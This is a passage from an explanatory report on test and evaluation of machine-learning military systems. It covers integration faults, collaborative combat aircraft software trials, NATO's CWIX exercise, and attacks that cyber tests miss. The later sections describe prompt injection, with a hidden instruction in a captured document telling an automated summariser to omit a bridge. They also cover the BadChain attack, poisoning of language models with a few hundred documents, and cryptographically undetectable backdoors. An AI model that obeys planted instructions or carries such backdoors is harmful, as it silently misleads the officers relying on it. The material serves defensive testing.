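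Testers have less research to draw on beyond the format level. *Test & Evaluation Best Practices for Machine Learning-Enabled Systems* (Chandrasekaran, Cody and colleagues, 2023) reviewed the literature and found much work on testing a model by itself but little on testing it after engineers have connected it to other software. It reports that practitioners often improvise.

### Valid messages, lost targets

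Suppose the detector sends the command system 1,000 contacts, or possible targets, in a week. The command system displays only those that score above 0.8, because officers have no time for the rest. With version 1 of the detector, 180 real targets and 40 false ones pass the threshold. The contractor retrains the network and delivers version 2, which ranks the contacts in the same order but scores them lower. Now 120 real targets and 10 false ones pass. Every message is valid, but the officers no longer see 60 real targets that version 1 would have shown them.

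An accuracy test could miss the change as well. Mean average precision, the measure used in the fog experiment, depends on how a detector ranks its detections, not on the scores themselves. If both versions draw the same boxes and rank them in the same order, they get the same result.

Version 2's scores may even be more accurate than version 1's. The 90 contacts that disappeared from the screen included 60 real targets, or 67 per cent. Version 1 had scored all 90 above 0.8, which overstated the chance that they were real. If version 2 scores them at about 0.67, the contractor has corrected a fault in the detector, and the officers see fewer targets only because nobody adjusted the command system for the new scores.

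The repair can be simple. If version 2's scores are the squares of version 1's, a contact that used to score 0.85 now scores 0.72, and a threshold of 0.64 brings back the same 220 contacts. Whether the army wants them back depends on the task. About 92 per cent of the contacts on the version 2 screen are real, compared with 82 per cent before, and an officer who spends two minutes on each contact saves three hours a week. A commander who is short of staff might accept seeing fewer contacts to save that time, but one who expects an attack probably would not.

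Testers can catch this kind of change by recording the pictures once, replaying them through each version and then the real command system, and counting the contacts that reach the screen. A drop from 220 contacts to 130 is obvious even if nobody knows which contacts are real. The method works on a sealed package, provided the package accepts recorded pictures. Live flights are a worse way to find the fault, because version 2 would show about 13 of 20 trucks that version 1 would have shown, and testers could easily blame the weather.

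### Labels, error margins and clocks

Two systems can also use the same class name for different things. Suppose the contractor's staff labelled self-propelled guns as tanks, because both have tracks and a turret, but the command system lists the two separately. The command system will record each gun the detector reports as a "tank", and an officer searching for enemy artillery will not find these guns. Testers who lack the training pictures have to show the detector borderline vehicles and note how it labels them.

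Two systems can also use the same unit but define uncertainty differently. Suppose the drone reports a position with an error of 20 metres, meaning that half of its reported positions fall within 20 metres of the truck, but the command system treats the figure as the radius that contains 95 per cent of them. If the errors follow a normal distribution and are equally large in every direction, the 95 per cent radius is about 42 metres. A patrol that searches only the 20-metre circle will miss half the trucks. Testers can find the mismatch by counting how many of a few hundred reported positions fall within the stated radius of the surveyed ones.

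Timing errors are harder to see because they can appear after a change unrelated to clocks. Suppose a drone is tracking a truck travelling at 60 km/h, or about 17 metres a second, and stamps each report with the time when the network finishes processing the picture instead of when the camera took it. If processing takes 0.2 seconds, the reported position is about 3 metres out of date. A larger, more accurate network that takes 1.5 seconds increases the error to 25 metres. If the command system merges reports from different sensors only when they lie within 20 metres of each other, it now shows the one truck as two.

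### Models that react to each other

Some faults cannot be traced to a single component. The Department of Defense uses the term "emergent behavior" for coherent behaviour of a whole system that engineers could not readily predict from its parts. In one of its examples, people on a telephone line with a delay repeatedly start and stop speaking at the same moment, even though each of them is behaving sensibly.

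Models trained separately can fall into a similar pattern. Suppose two drones should fly 100 metres apart, and each has a learned controller that watches the other drone and corrects the gap. The contractor trained each controller beside a partner that always flew straight. Each controller overcorrects slightly, moving its drone 1.2 metres for every metre of error. With such a partner, an error of 20 metres shrinks to 4 metres after one correction and to less than 1 metre after two.

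Two of these drones start 80 metres apart. Each moves 24 metres away from the other, so the gap grows to 128 metres. Each then moves 33.6 metres closer, which reduces the gap to 61 metres. The error grows by 40 per cent with every correction, and after the fourth the drones are only 23 metres apart.

A controller that corrects *k* metres for each metre of error leaves a fraction 1 − *k* of the error if its partner flies straight, but 1 − 2*k* if the partner reacts in the same way. The error therefore shrinks towards zero for any *k* between 0 and 2 if the partner flies straight, but only for *k* between 0 and 1 if both drones react. An engineer could read *k* from a hand-written controller and do this calculation before any flight, but could not read it from a neural network, whose response may also vary with speed, light or distance. Testers can estimate the response by moving one drone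 and measuring what the other does, but they also have to fly the two together.

The Pentagon's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office (CDAO), whose test frameworks the Department of Defense summarises in its guidebook, warns that AI components may have to be trained together to be compatible. To test for emergent behaviour, it recommends free-play tests, in which people and machines act without a script, and then investigating anything unexpected. It acknowledges that there is no off-the-shelf way to measure emergence. It also expects more emergent behaviour after fielding, when systems start to interact in larger numbers than any test range could assemble. The guidebook adds that testers should record each occurrence throughout development, since a long record can help designers and the people who plan how the force will use the system.

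### False confirmation

Commanders place more trust in a report when a second source confirms it. Suppose half the objects that a drone inspects are trucks and half are haystacks under tarpaulins. Its detector identifies 90 per cent of the trucks and 10 per cent of the haystacks as trucks. An object reported as a truck therefore has a 90 per cent chance of being one, or odds of 9 to 1. If another contractor's drone, which is equally accurate and whose mistakes are unrelated to the first drone's, also reports a truck, the odds rise to 81 to 1, a chance of 98.8 per cent.

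But both contractors may have trained their detectors on the same public pictures. If the detectors always agree, even when they are wrong, the second report adds nothing and the chance that the object is a truck stays at 90 per cent. One in ten "confirmed" trucks would then be a haystack, while the commander expects about one in 82.

To measure the overlap, testers can show both detectors the same 1,000 haystacks. If each detector mistakes 100 of them for trucks and the mistakes are unrelated, the two should share roughly 10 mistakes. If they share 70 instead, then when both report a truck, they are right only about 92 per cent of the time, even if they succeed and fail independently on real trucks. Testing the detectors separately would not reveal this, because each one's error rate is the same however many mistakes the two share.

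A network can make a single detection look as if a second detector had confirmed it. If an ally's system receives the drone's report, gives it a new reference number and sends it back, the command system may count the same observation twice. Testers can check for this by injecting a single report and counting the separate sightings the officer sees.

### Combinations of versions

Each supplier updates its own product on its own schedule, so several versions are often in service together. If the detector, the drone's radio software, the army's command system and an ally's command system each have three versions in use, there are 81 possible combinations. A fifth system with three versions would raise the total to 243. As with the flight conditions in the earlier example, testing nine of the 81 combinations can cover every pair of versions from different systems.

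With conventional software, engineers can often limit this work by keeping the interface fixed and listing what changed behind it. For a retrained model, there may be no useful list, because its behaviour can shift slightly for every input, as the scores did in version 2, and the contractor may not know which shifts matter to another company's product.

### Five activities, one step at a time

The CDAO divides the testing of an integrated system into five activities, which the Department of Defense describes as a core but not exhaustive list.

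Functionality testing checks whether the system does its intended work and meets its requirements once the parts are connected. The office recommends including edge cases and changes that the training data did not cover, such as new hardware elsewhere in the system. For the drone, testers could fit a lighter camera mount that vibrates more.

Reliability testing estimates the probability that the system will perform a function for a stated time under stated conditions. For an AI component, testers also look for drift, a fall in performance as the inputs become less like the training data. Security testers look for weaknesses, including components that give an attacker a way to reach better-protected neighbours.

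Compatibility testing checks that components work with each other and in their operating environment, including on different operating systems. An update to another component can make the AI component incompatible, and retraining may fix this. Interoperability testing, as the office defines it, checks that the components work independently and communicate smoothly with each other. Testers are also supposed to examine how different versions work together, how the AI component's behaviour changes during integration and how it handles input from the other components.

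These categories overlap, and a gap in a test plan can go unnoticed where they meet. The office's description of interoperability covers communication and some of the meaning, but whether the joint task succeeds falls mostly under functionality. A team that reports only on the interoperability activity could therefore give the detector a good result without counting the targets on the officer's screen.

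The CDAO advises integrating an AI component only after the rest of the system is stable and the component has been tested by itself with operationally realistic data. Engineers who know how the component behaves alone can then adjust it without guessing. *Enhancing Testing Evaluation of AI Enabled DoD Systems using MBSE* (2024), a set of slides from the non-profit research organisation MITRE, describes a similar sequence in which developers test the model as a sub-component and share the results with government testers, and the integrated system later collects logs and monitors for drift.

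For each step of integration, testers choose measurements and pass marks and record what has changed since the last step. Suppose the army has 200 recorded scenes with one truck in each and adds the parts of the drone system one by one:

| Parts connected | Trucks correctly reported, of 200 |
|---|---|
| Detector alone | 184 |
| Cropping and rescaling software added | 181 |
| Map-position software added | 174 |
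| Radio link and command system added | 121 |
| Officer added | 116 |

The count falls by 53 trucks at the command system step, far more than at any other, so the engineers would look there for a threshold or a mismatched class. If the army had connected everything on the first day, it would have seen only the final figure of 116 and would have had five places to search.

If the engineers retrain the network, the CDAO wants the component tested again before integration resumes, so the team returns to the first step in the table. The early steps cannot detect a feedback loop between two drones, because it can appear only when both are flying. The schedule therefore needs to allow enough time in the last steps for the team to find a fault and start again.

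### Joint interoperability certification

The developmental test guidebook refers readers to version 3.0 of the Department of Defense's *Interoperability Process Guide*, which gives the procedures and requirements for the Joint Interoperability Test Command's certificate.

The evidence has to be ready early because the Department of Defense requires the interoperability, safety and cybersecurity certificates before operational testing and before fielding. The programme manager sets up an integrated test planning group to work out which tests will support the certificates, and the test plan should include developmental events that evaluate interoperability. For the drone, the group would need to schedule trials with the real command system well before the reconnaissance platoon takes part in the drone's operational test.

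This order is a problem for machine learning because operational testing, which produces the best evidence on whether the joint task succeeds, comes after the certificate. The army can reduce the problem by bringing officers into developmental trials and by replaying recorded contacts through the command system. The certificate is also based on the versions that the testers examined. Version 2 of the detector uses the same message format as version 1, so a rule that requires a new test only when the interface changes would not require one for version 2. Somebody has to decide whether a retrained model needs to be tested again.

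The guidebook contains a table that shows testers where six features of machine-learning systems matter for eight kinds of certification and approval. The interoperability column has entries for only two features. For human-machine teaming, it lists human factors and the concept of employment, which is the plan for how the force will use the system. For robustness, it lists emergent behaviour. The cells for data quality, brittleness, vulnerability to attack and the development process are blank.

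Both entries are sensible, because an officer's reading of "0.87" is a human factor and the choice of a 0.8 threshold is part of the concept of employment. The guidebook says that certifiers of joint interoperability need to know how badly a model can perform at its worst, how likely that is, and how the rest of the system handles it.

The blank cells are harder to defend, because the same guidebook's advice on interoperability testing warns that outputs change when developers train new versions on updated data. That ties interoperability directly to data quality and the development process. Brittleness also affects interoperability. Suppose a truck's score wavers between 0.79 and 0.81 as the drone circles, repeatedly crossing the command system's threshold. If the system assigns a new track number each time, the officer can see one truck as a column of six within a minute, even though the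 detector's output has barely changed.

The table summarises the discussion around it, and an empty cell does not rule out a connection. But a test team that used it as a checklist could plan its interoperability work without any tests of small input changes or retrained models. Adding a requirement to replay slightly altered pictures and count the tracks on the screen would take little effort.

### Open architectures

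A modular open architecture can reduce integration work. The buyer controls a set of published interfaces, and any supplier's module that follows them should be able to replace another's. The CDAO recommends modular designs because they keep the scope of integration testing manageable.

The US Air Force is trying this with its collaborative combat aircraft, uncrewed jets that will fly alongside crewed fighters. The Autonomy Government Reference Architecture (A-GRA) divides the software into flight autonomy, which handles basic flying and safety, and mission autonomy, which works out how to carry out a pilot's general instructions. An Air Force officer called mission autonomy "essentially the pilot in the seat", according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Anduril CCA Switches AI Pilots Midflight*. A-GRA standardises interfaces and reference code, and a development kit helps companies write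 mission software for it, according to Mobility Engineering Technology's *Air Force Validates Software Architecture for Collaborative Combat Aircraft Program*. The aircraft's manufacturer has to integrate the flight and mission software.

The Air Force and its contractors announced several flights in 2026. Air Force Times' *US Air Force’s CCA program advances with auto-flying software integration* (2026) covers the YFQ-42A, and ExecutiveGov's *F-22 Pilot Directs YFQ-44A CCA in Airborne Control Test* covers an October demonstration.

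| Date | Aircraft and maker | Mission software | Reported result |
|---|---|---|---|
| February | YFQ-42A, General Atomics | Sidekick, from Collins Aerospace | Followed commands from an operator on the ground for more than four hours |
| 24 February | YFQ-44A, Anduril | Hivemind, from Shield AI, then Lattice, from Anduril | Completed the same test points with each, switching in flight |
| October | YFQ-44A, Anduril | Not disclosed | Carried out broad orders from an F-22 pilot, including simulated combat tasks |

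The US Air Force's *Air Force validates open architecture, expands Collaborative Combat Aircraft ecosystem* concludes that mission software can be separated from particular aircraft. The flights support this, but the February announcements cover only three of the six possible pairings of two aircraft with three software packages. Anduril made both the aircraft and the software in one of the three, so that pairing provides little evidence about exchange between companies. Flying Sidekick on the YFQ-44A and Hivemind on the YFQ-42A would be a stronger test of the claim that any compliant software will run on any compliant aircraft.

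The standard also did not eliminate the engineering work. Anduril told Air Force Times that it had worked with Shield AI on the integration for several months. In a company release published by ASDNews, *YFQ-44A Flies with Mission Autonomy Software from Anduril* (2026), Anduril called the integration a significant technical task and credited early use of A-GRA for its speed. Anduril also said the result opened the next critical phase of testing.

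General Atomics' *GA-ASI Achieves New Milestone With Semi-Autonomous CCA Flight* (2026) claims "robust and reliable data exchange" between the Sidekick software and the aircraft's mission systems, and precise execution of commands. Four hours of correctly followed commands is good evidence that the systems can read each other's data formats, and some evidence that they interpret the data the same way. It is much weaker evidence of how the software would perform in combat, when orders conflict and radio links fail.

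Two systems can meet the same interface standard and still behave differently. Suppose a pilot orders an uncrewed aircraft to search a valley. One mission package flies the aircraft low and slow along the river, while another keeps it high and covers the valley in two quick passes. Both accept the same message and both report "search complete". But a pilot who has trained with the first package will expect the aircraft to be near the river, and may plan an attack run through the airspace where the second package turns the aircraft.

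The flight of 24 February had a good design for studying this. Both packages flew the same test points in the same aircraft on the same day, so most of the differences between their results should come from the software. To learn about teamwork, testers would need to compare not only whether each package finished but also, for example, how far apart the two flight paths were, how long each package took to respond, and whether a pilot could predict what the aircraft would do next.

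Frequent updates raise the same problem. Air & Space Forces Magazine explains that the split lets contractors change mission software often without compromising the aircraft's basic safety and airworthiness. But it doesn't protect the joint task. A new package with a different definition of "close escort" could comply fully with A-GRA, fly safely and still get in the fighter's way.

The October demonstration added a crewed fighter. *US Air Force F-22 pilot controls unmanned FQ-44 in flight* (Stassis, 2026) reports that the F-22 pilot acted as an airborne "quarterback", giving the uncrewed aircraft high-level directions without steering it. The Air Force plans to use the data in further software integration and developmental testing. According to *F-22 directs YFQ-44A drone in airborne autonomy test* (Singsit, 2026), it did not disclose the manoeuvres, simulated tasks or software, so outsiders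 cannot judge how demanding the test was. The test also involved only one uncrewed aircraft, so there could be no feedback between two of them.

Anduril and General Atomics had won production contracts four months earlier, in June. The Air Force wants 500 combat-ready aircraft by 2032 and 1,000 in all, so much of the evidence on how these aircraft behave together will come after it has committed to buying them. Aviation Week's *U.S. Air Force Prepares To Put Its CCAs To The Test* reports that the service is preparing to test them in a larger exercise called Emerald Flag, which may help provide that evidence.

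### NATO's interoperability exercise

Allied armies face the same difficulties with systems from dozens of governments. NATO's main venue for testing how these systems work together is CWIX, the Coalition Warrior Interoperability Exercise, held each June in Bydgoszcz, Poland. Engineers and operators connect national command systems and information services, find what fails, and often fix it on the spot. A British government account, *CWIX 2026 interoperability in action* (2026), describes testing experimental and nearly service-ready systems in realistic scenarios.

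Some of this work checks whether systems conform to specifications. NATO's rapid deployable corps in Greece sent 15 people in 2026 to test its systems against the Federated Mission Networking Spiral 5 specifications (NRDC-GR, 2026). Federated Mission Networking is NATO's common framework for joining national networks, and each spiral is a new release of its specifications.

In the 2025 exercise, participants from 40 nations ran more than 25,000 tests on 573 capabilities and systems, according to NATO Joint Force Training Centre's *Coalition Warrior Interoperability Exercise* (2025). For 2026, NATO's communications agency, NCIA (2026), again gives more than 25,000 tests, but Polskie Radio's *NATO's largest interoperability exercise wraps up in Poland with 40,000 system tests* (2026) gives more than 40,000. The two may have counted different things, such as planned test cases and completed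 ones. NATO Allied Command Transformation (2026), which runs CWIX, puts attendance at more than 4,000 people from 46 nations.

The figure of 25,000 counts all tests run, whether or not they passed, and those tests cover only part of the possible exchanges. The 573 systems at the 2025 exercise form about 164,000 pairs, so even if every test had examined a different pair, the exercise would have reached only 15 per cent of them. Many pairs have no reason to exchange anything, so coverage of the pairs that do may be much higher, but repeated tests of the same pair reduce it.

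Allied Command Transformation describes CWIX as a venue for command-and-control capabilities and information technology services, so a detector like the drone's would probably take part as one data source within a command system. The army could still replay its 1,000 recorded contacts through its own command system into an ally's, once with each version of the detector, and ask the ally's officers to report what they see. If the ally displays contacts that score above 0.7 and the army uses 0.8, the two headquarters will see different sets of contacts in the same valley, even though their networks have exchanged every message correctly.

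## Which attacks can an ordinary cyber test miss?

When version 2 of the detector scored its contacts lower, the command system's threshold of 0.8 hid 60 real targets from the officers by accident. An intruder could hide targets on purpose by raising the threshold to 0.95. The intruder would need to change one number in a settings file, and all the software would still work as its programmers intended.

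A conventional cyber test looks for ways into a system and checks what an intruder could reach from there. Scanning software compares the installed programs with public lists of known flaws. Testers look for weak settings, such as a factory password or an unused network port left open. They also try to gain higher privileges, for example by moving from a mechanic's account on a maintenance laptop to an administrator's account on the drone. *Test and Evaluation of Systems with Embedded Artificial Intelligence Components* (Smith, 2023), a set of slides from Sandia National Laboratories, distinguishes ordinary testing, which compares a system with its specification, from cyber assessment, which looks for weaknesses that remain even when the system meets its specification.

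The drone could pass a thorough cyber test and still miss a truck with a painted roof, because the painter needs no password and exploits no software flaw.

| Attack | Access the attacker needs | What a tester could observe |
|---|---|---|
| Altered model file or threshold | Permission to change files on the drone or at the command post | A file or setting that differs from the approved one |
| Adversarial input | Control of the scene or the picture data, and ideally a copy of the model or a similar one | A large fall in score after a small change |
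| Theft of the model or its training data | A copied file, a captured drone or the ability to send many queries | Unusual numbers or patterns of queries |
| Instructions hidden in text | The ability to write something that a language model will read | Outputs that change when one sentence is removed |
| Data poisoning | The ability to add or alter some training data | Odd examples, if the tester has the data |
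| Backdoor | Influence over the training data, the training process or the finished model | Normal behaviour until the trigger appears |

### Altered files and settings

A trained model is a file, and anyone with permission to overwrite it can substitute another. A cyber tester who finds that a mechanic's account can write to a folder may rate this as a minor fault if they don't know that the folder holds the model. Smith lists readable configuration files, flaws in software libraries and unsecured data stores among the cyber risks to a machine-learning component. Permission to read a file can also matter, because an enemy who learns that the threshold is 0.8 knows that a truck scoring 0.87 will disappear from the officer's screen if its score falls by 0.08.

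Comparing cryptographic fingerprints, as described earlier, would reveal a substituted model, but testers also have to check the surrounding files. If an intruder swaps "tank" and "truck" in the list of class names, the detector will report tanks as trucks even though the model file is intact. A contractor's digital signature shows where the files came from, but an employee could have tampered with them before the contractor signed them.

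### Adversarial inputs

An adversarial input is one that somebody has altered to make a model give a wrong output. A toy detector shows why very small alterations can be enough. It multiplies each of 150,528 pixel values by a weight and adds the results to get a score. Changing any pixel by one brightness step moves the score up or down by 0.00001. If a tester changes every pixel by one step at random, most of the effects cancel out, and the score typically moves by about 0.004. An attacker who knows the weights can choose the direction of each change so that they all lower the score, by a total of 1.5. That is far more than is needed to hide a truck that scores 0.87.

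A neural network often behaves roughly like a sum when the changes to a given picture are small. A test with random noise can therefore make a detector look robust when a deliberate change of the same size would defeat it.

An attacker on the ground cannot set individual pixels. A painted pattern has to work from several distances and angles and in changing light, so it usually has to be large enough to see. The National Academies' *AI Technical Risks Under Operational Conditions* (2023), a chapter of an advisory study for the US Air Force, cites altered stop signs that a classifier labelled as speed limit signs. To test the drone, the army could fly it over trucks with a designed pattern painted on their roofs and trucks with a random pattern in the same colours. If both patterns hide trucks equally well, the detector has a general problem with painted roofs, and the enemy can exploit it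 without knowing anything about the model.

Developers can add correctly labelled adversarial inputs to the training data to teach the model to resist them. The National Academies committee found that this often reduces performance, as does training for provable robustness, and that such defences do not work against new kinds of attack. A detector that passes a test using last year's attack patterns may therefore fail against newer ones.

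### Theft of the model or its training data

An attacker can copy a model's file or reconstruct part of its contents from the model's answers. In a model inversion attack, the attacker sends many inputs and uses the responses to work out features of the training data. The National Academies committee warns that this can succeed with only limited access to the model. The army's training data might reveal which foreign vehicles it has photographed, and from what angle. Copying the training or test data, even without altering it, would also help an enemy find inputs that make the detector fail.

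The answers can also serve as labels for training a substitute model. An online service can limit the number of queries and log them, so its operators may notice a customer who sends 100,000 nearly identical pictures. Neither safeguard helps once the enemy has shot down a drone and recovered it in working order. At five pictures a second, the enemy could run 432,000 queries a day without the drone's owner seeing them.

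Testers can measure the risk by attempting the theft themselves. They might train a substitute on 50,000 of the detector's outputs, then check how often the two agree on new pictures and how often a pattern designed against the substitute also fools the detector. If either rate is high, the designers could stop the package from reporting exact scores or make it erase its model when someone opens the case. The committee suggests countering inversion with differential privacy, a training method that adds calculated noise to limit how much any one example can affect the model.

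### Instructions hidden in text

The drone's detector does not read text, but a language model at the command post might. Such a model typically receives its operator's instructions and the documents it processes as one sequence of text, and nothing in its design guarantees that it will treat a sentence in a document as information rather than as an instruction. This weakness is widely known as prompt injection.

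For example, the army might use a language model to summarise captured documents. An enemy leaves behind a supply report containing an instruction for any automated reader to omit the northern bridge. The file contains no malicious code, so a virus scanner passes it, and the officer receives a fluent summary that doesn't mention the bridge. A tester can detect the effect by having the model summarise the document with and without the instruction and comparing the results.

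*Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026) describes a related attack called BadChain, which alters some of the worked examples in a language model's prompt. The attacker needs no access to the model's parameters or training data. When a question contains the attacker's trigger, the model follows a false step in its reasoning. The attack succeeded 97 per cent of the time on average against GPT-4, a 2023 model, and models that reasoned better were more susceptible.

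The possible damage depends on what the model has permission to do. If it can only write summaries, the worst result is a misleading summary. If it can also send messages or change the list of targets, whoever writes a document the model reads may be able to do the same through the model. A cyber test will miss this attack if it checks the permissions of people and programs but not the actions a document's author can trigger through the model.

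### Data poisoning

Data poisoning means deliberately corrupting training data so that the trained model misbehaves. The attacker may never touch the army's computers, because developers often collect data from public websites that anyone can edit. A model that learns from pictures taken in service is also exposed, since the enemy controls part of what the drone sees. Checking the labels may not help, because some backdoor attacks leave the training labels unchanged. The National Academies committee calls these attacks particularly insidious.

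Researchers from the AI company Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute tested whether a few bad examples among billions of good ones make much difference to a language model. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) report training 72 models from scratch, with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters. They mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into the training text. Each document contained ordinary text, a trigger phrase and then gibberish, so that the model would learn to produce gibberish after the trigger.

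They measured the effect with perplexity, which is higher when text is less predictable. A rise of 50 after the trigger meant a noticeable loss of quality. With 250 documents, the rise exceeded 200 in models of every size, but 100 documents were not enough for a successful attack. For the largest model, the 250 documents made up only 0.00016 per cent of the training text. That model was trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest ones, but this gave it no evident protection.

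The result suggests that spot checks are a weak defence. If documents in the largest model's training set of 260 billion tokens (words or parts of words) averaged 1,000 tokens, the set would contain 260 million documents. An inspector who read 10,000 of them at random would have about a 1 per cent chance of seeing any of the 250 poisoned documents. A contract that allowed up to 0.1 per cent of the data to be unverified would permit about 260,000 unverified documents, roughly a thousand times the number of poisoned ones.

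Many buyers start with an existing model and fine-tune it, which means training it further on a smaller dataset of their own. Souly and colleagues also poisoned the fine-tuning data, teaching a model with 8 billion parameters to comply with harmful requests when a trigger was present. The attack's success again depended mainly on the number of poisoned examples, and raising the number of clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000 had little effect.

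These experiments used simple backdoors, and the figure of 250 may not apply to more complicated behaviour or to picture detectors. Another of the backdoors made a model switch from English to German, but further training on clean text gradually weakened it. The researchers did not test whether the gibberish backdoor would survive the safety training that developers normally add before release, and they describe earlier evidence on this as inconclusive. In one study that Reese and colleagues cite, the effects of poisoning 0.1 per cent of the initial training data survived later training for three of four attack goals.

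### Backdoors that testing cannot find

A dishonest developer can also build a backdoor directly, without poisoning. For example, a version of the detector could read the last binary digit of the brightness value at 32 chosen pixels. If the digits match a secret pattern, it reports no trucks, and otherwise it works normally.

In an ordinary picture, each of these digits is about equally likely to be 0 or 1, so the pattern turns up by chance once in 2^32 (about 4.3 billion) pictures. A million random tests would have about a 0.02 per cent chance of finding it. At 0.2 seconds per picture, those tests would take more than two days on the drone's processor. Trying every pattern would take 27 years, even for a tester who knew which pixels to change.

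The search methods described earlier don't help either. A picture with 31 of the 32 digits right gets the same score as one with none right, so the score can't guide a search program towards the trigger. The attacker, however, needs to change at most 32 pixels by one brightness step each. These changes have to be made to the digital picture between the camera and the network, because paint on a roof can't control exact pixel values. A painted trigger has to work over a range of pixel values, so it is easier to find by search, though random tests may still never include it.

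An engineer with the network's parameters might spot the 32-digit check and work out the pattern. Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) prove in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* that a dishonest developer can hide a backdoor better than this. They call a backdoor undetectable if no efficient program can distinguish the backdoored model from an honestly trained one noticeably better than by guessing. A program is efficient if its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of a security parameter, such as the length of the secret key. An advantage over guessing is noticeable unless it shrinks faster than one divided by every fixed power of that parameter.

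The first construction uses digital signatures. A signer produces signatures with a secret key, and anyone can check them with a public key but can't use that key to forge them. The developer adds a signature check to the network, which treats one part of each input as a message and another part as its signature. Ordinary inputs fail the check, and the network gives its normal answer. To trigger the backdoor, the attacker calculates a valid signature for a picture and writes it into the picture with tiny changes. The network then gives the answer the attacker wants.

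This kind of backdoor can be planted in any model. It depends on the assumption, shared by most modern cryptography, that there are one-way functions, which are easy to calculate but infeasible to reverse. Under that assumption, nobody without the secret key can efficiently find even one input on which the backdoored model and the original differ. This holds even for someone who can read the whole network, although they may see that it contains a signature check, which black-box tests cannot reveal.

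The second construction withstands inspection of the parameters, but only for particular kinds of network. One such network has a single layer of cosine functions, whose weights the developer is supposed to draw at random, followed by a trained output layer. A dishonest developer instead draws the first layer's weights from a rigged distribution that looks random to anyone without the secret key. Adding the key to any input shifts every cosine by half a cycle, which reverses its sign. If three equally weighted cosines give 0.6, −0.2 and 0.3, their sum is 0.7. Adding the key changes them to −0.6, 0.2 and −0.3, so the sum becomes −0.7 and the classification flips.

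The proof assumes that no efficient program can solve certain problems about lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions. Designers of encryption meant to resist quantum computers make the same assumption. Under this assumption, the inspector cannot detect the backdoor even with the weights, the architecture and the training data. But anyone who sees the same input with and without the key can easily steal the key by subtracting one from the other. Goldwasser and colleagues call the construction a proof of concept and have not extended it to networks with many layers, all of them trained, such as the drone's detector.

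The theorem also limits formal verification. Suppose an efficient tool could prove that honestly trained networks of this kind resist small changes to their inputs. It would have to fail on the backdoored version, where a small change to any input can flip the answer, and that failure would reveal the backdoor. If the assumption about lattices is right, no efficient program can reveal the backdoor, so no such tool can exist for these networks.

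A buyer can reduce the risk of a backdoor without being able to detect one. The army could supply the random numbers for training and require proof that the contractor followed an agreed procedure. This adds a great deal of computation, and it is much harder to arrange when the army is also paying the contractor to choose the procedure. The drone could also add random noise to several copies of each picture and average the detector's results, which disrupts triggers that depend on changes smaller than the noise. However, an attacker who knows the noise level can design a larger trigger, and adding more noise makes the detector less accurate. Retraining isn't a dependable fix, because Goldwasser and colleagues show how to rebuild any network so that it gives the same answers but standard training steps no longer change it.

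### Backdoors installed only through data

An outsider who can only poison data has less power than a dishonest contractor. *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) considers attackers who can convey the rule for recognising triggers only through the labels of training examples. If the trained model reacts correctly to new triggers, it must have learned the rule from those examples. A defender with as many labelled examples could repeat the training and learn the rule too. If a rule is too hard to learn from examples, the attacker cannot install it this way.

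Kaneko tested this with two secret rules on lists of 16 numbers, using four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. Under the easy rule, a list was a trigger if the number in one secret position was at least 512. After training on 10,000 triggers, the attacker's models distinguished new triggers from other lists with 86 to 94 per cent accuracy, and the defender's models did so with 85 to 93 per cent accuracy. Under the hard rule, which combined all 16 numbers using secret weights, both the attacker's and the defender's models stayed at about 50 per cent, no better than guessing, although the attacker's models had memorised many of their training examples.

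In practice, examples of the trigger are hard to get. In another experiment, the trigger was a set of words that all had to appear in the text. The defender used an existing tool to propose likely triggers and labelled them by watching how the backdoored model reacted. This worked well when the trigger had one or two words, but with ten words, most attempts failed to reach 95 per cent accuracy within 10,000 examples. An army that has never seen its detector's trigger is in a worse position than the defender in the theorem. The theorem also does not protect against a contractor who edits the parameters or rigs the random numbers.

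### The TrojAI programme

TrojAI was the largest public attempt to detect backdoors in finished models. IARPA, the research agency of the US intelligence services, started it in 2020, and Reese and colleagues published its final report in January 2026. In repeated rounds, research teams submitted detection programs, which the organisers ran on models the teams had not seen. The rounds covered image classifiers, object detectors, language models, reinforcement learning and cybersecurity software. *Scanning Trojaned Models Using Out-of-Distribution Samples* (2025) reports that almost half the models in each set had backdoors and that the organisers supplied a few clean examples with every model.

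Two methods proved most useful. Weight analysis looks for statistical oddities in a model's parameters without running the model. It is fast, but it works best on small models and when the tester can compare the model with similar ones known to be clean or backdoored. Trigger inversion works backwards from a suspicious output to an input that would cause it. It takes much more computation, but Reese and colleagues judge it arguably more successful in the competitive rounds, especially as models grew.

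In one round with language models, four teams' best detectors scored a perfect 1.0 on ROC-AUC, which is the chance that a detector rates a randomly chosen backdoored model as more suspicious than a randomly chosen clean one. Guessing scores 0.5. But the organisers had included only backdoors that worked more than 95 per cent of the time. When they tried the same detectors on 12 models with less reliable backdoors, the results varied widely, and the worst detector did little better than guessing. Twelve models are too few to be conclusive, and in an earlier round on question answering, less reliable backdoors had made little difference, with a median fall of less than 0.05. Still, an unreliable backdoor can be useful in war. If a pattern hides each truck 30 per cent of the time, a column of 40 trucks will on average appear to have 28.

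The high share of backdoored models also makes the task look easier than it would be for a buyer. Suppose a detector catches 95 per cent of backdoored models and wrongly flags 5 per cent of clean ones. If half the models have backdoors, 95 per cent of its alarms are correct. If the army checks 1,000 models and only one has a backdoor, it can expect about 50 false alarms, and fewer than 2 per cent of the alarms will be correct.

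Some false alarms point to real weaknesses. Reese and colleagues found that clean models often learn misleading shortcuts, such as associating cows with grass, which an enemy can exploit much like a planted trigger. They call these shortcuts "natural Trojans". The effect on the drone is much the same whether a roof pattern works because of a saboteur or poor training pictures, but the army would need to know which before accusing the contractor.

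A recovered trigger can also be hard to interpret. In a related competition, one of the TrojAI evaluation teams used image-generating software to make recovered triggers look more natural, and 100 people then tried to identify them from a list of eight options. They recognised a clownfish 92 per cent of the time but a wood-grain texture only 5 per cent.

Even when a detector correctly identifies a backdoor, nobody has a way to remove it with certainty while preserving the model's normal performance. The programme did not cover language models with more than about 7 billion parameters, and its detectors received the complete model, which the drone's contractor does not supply.

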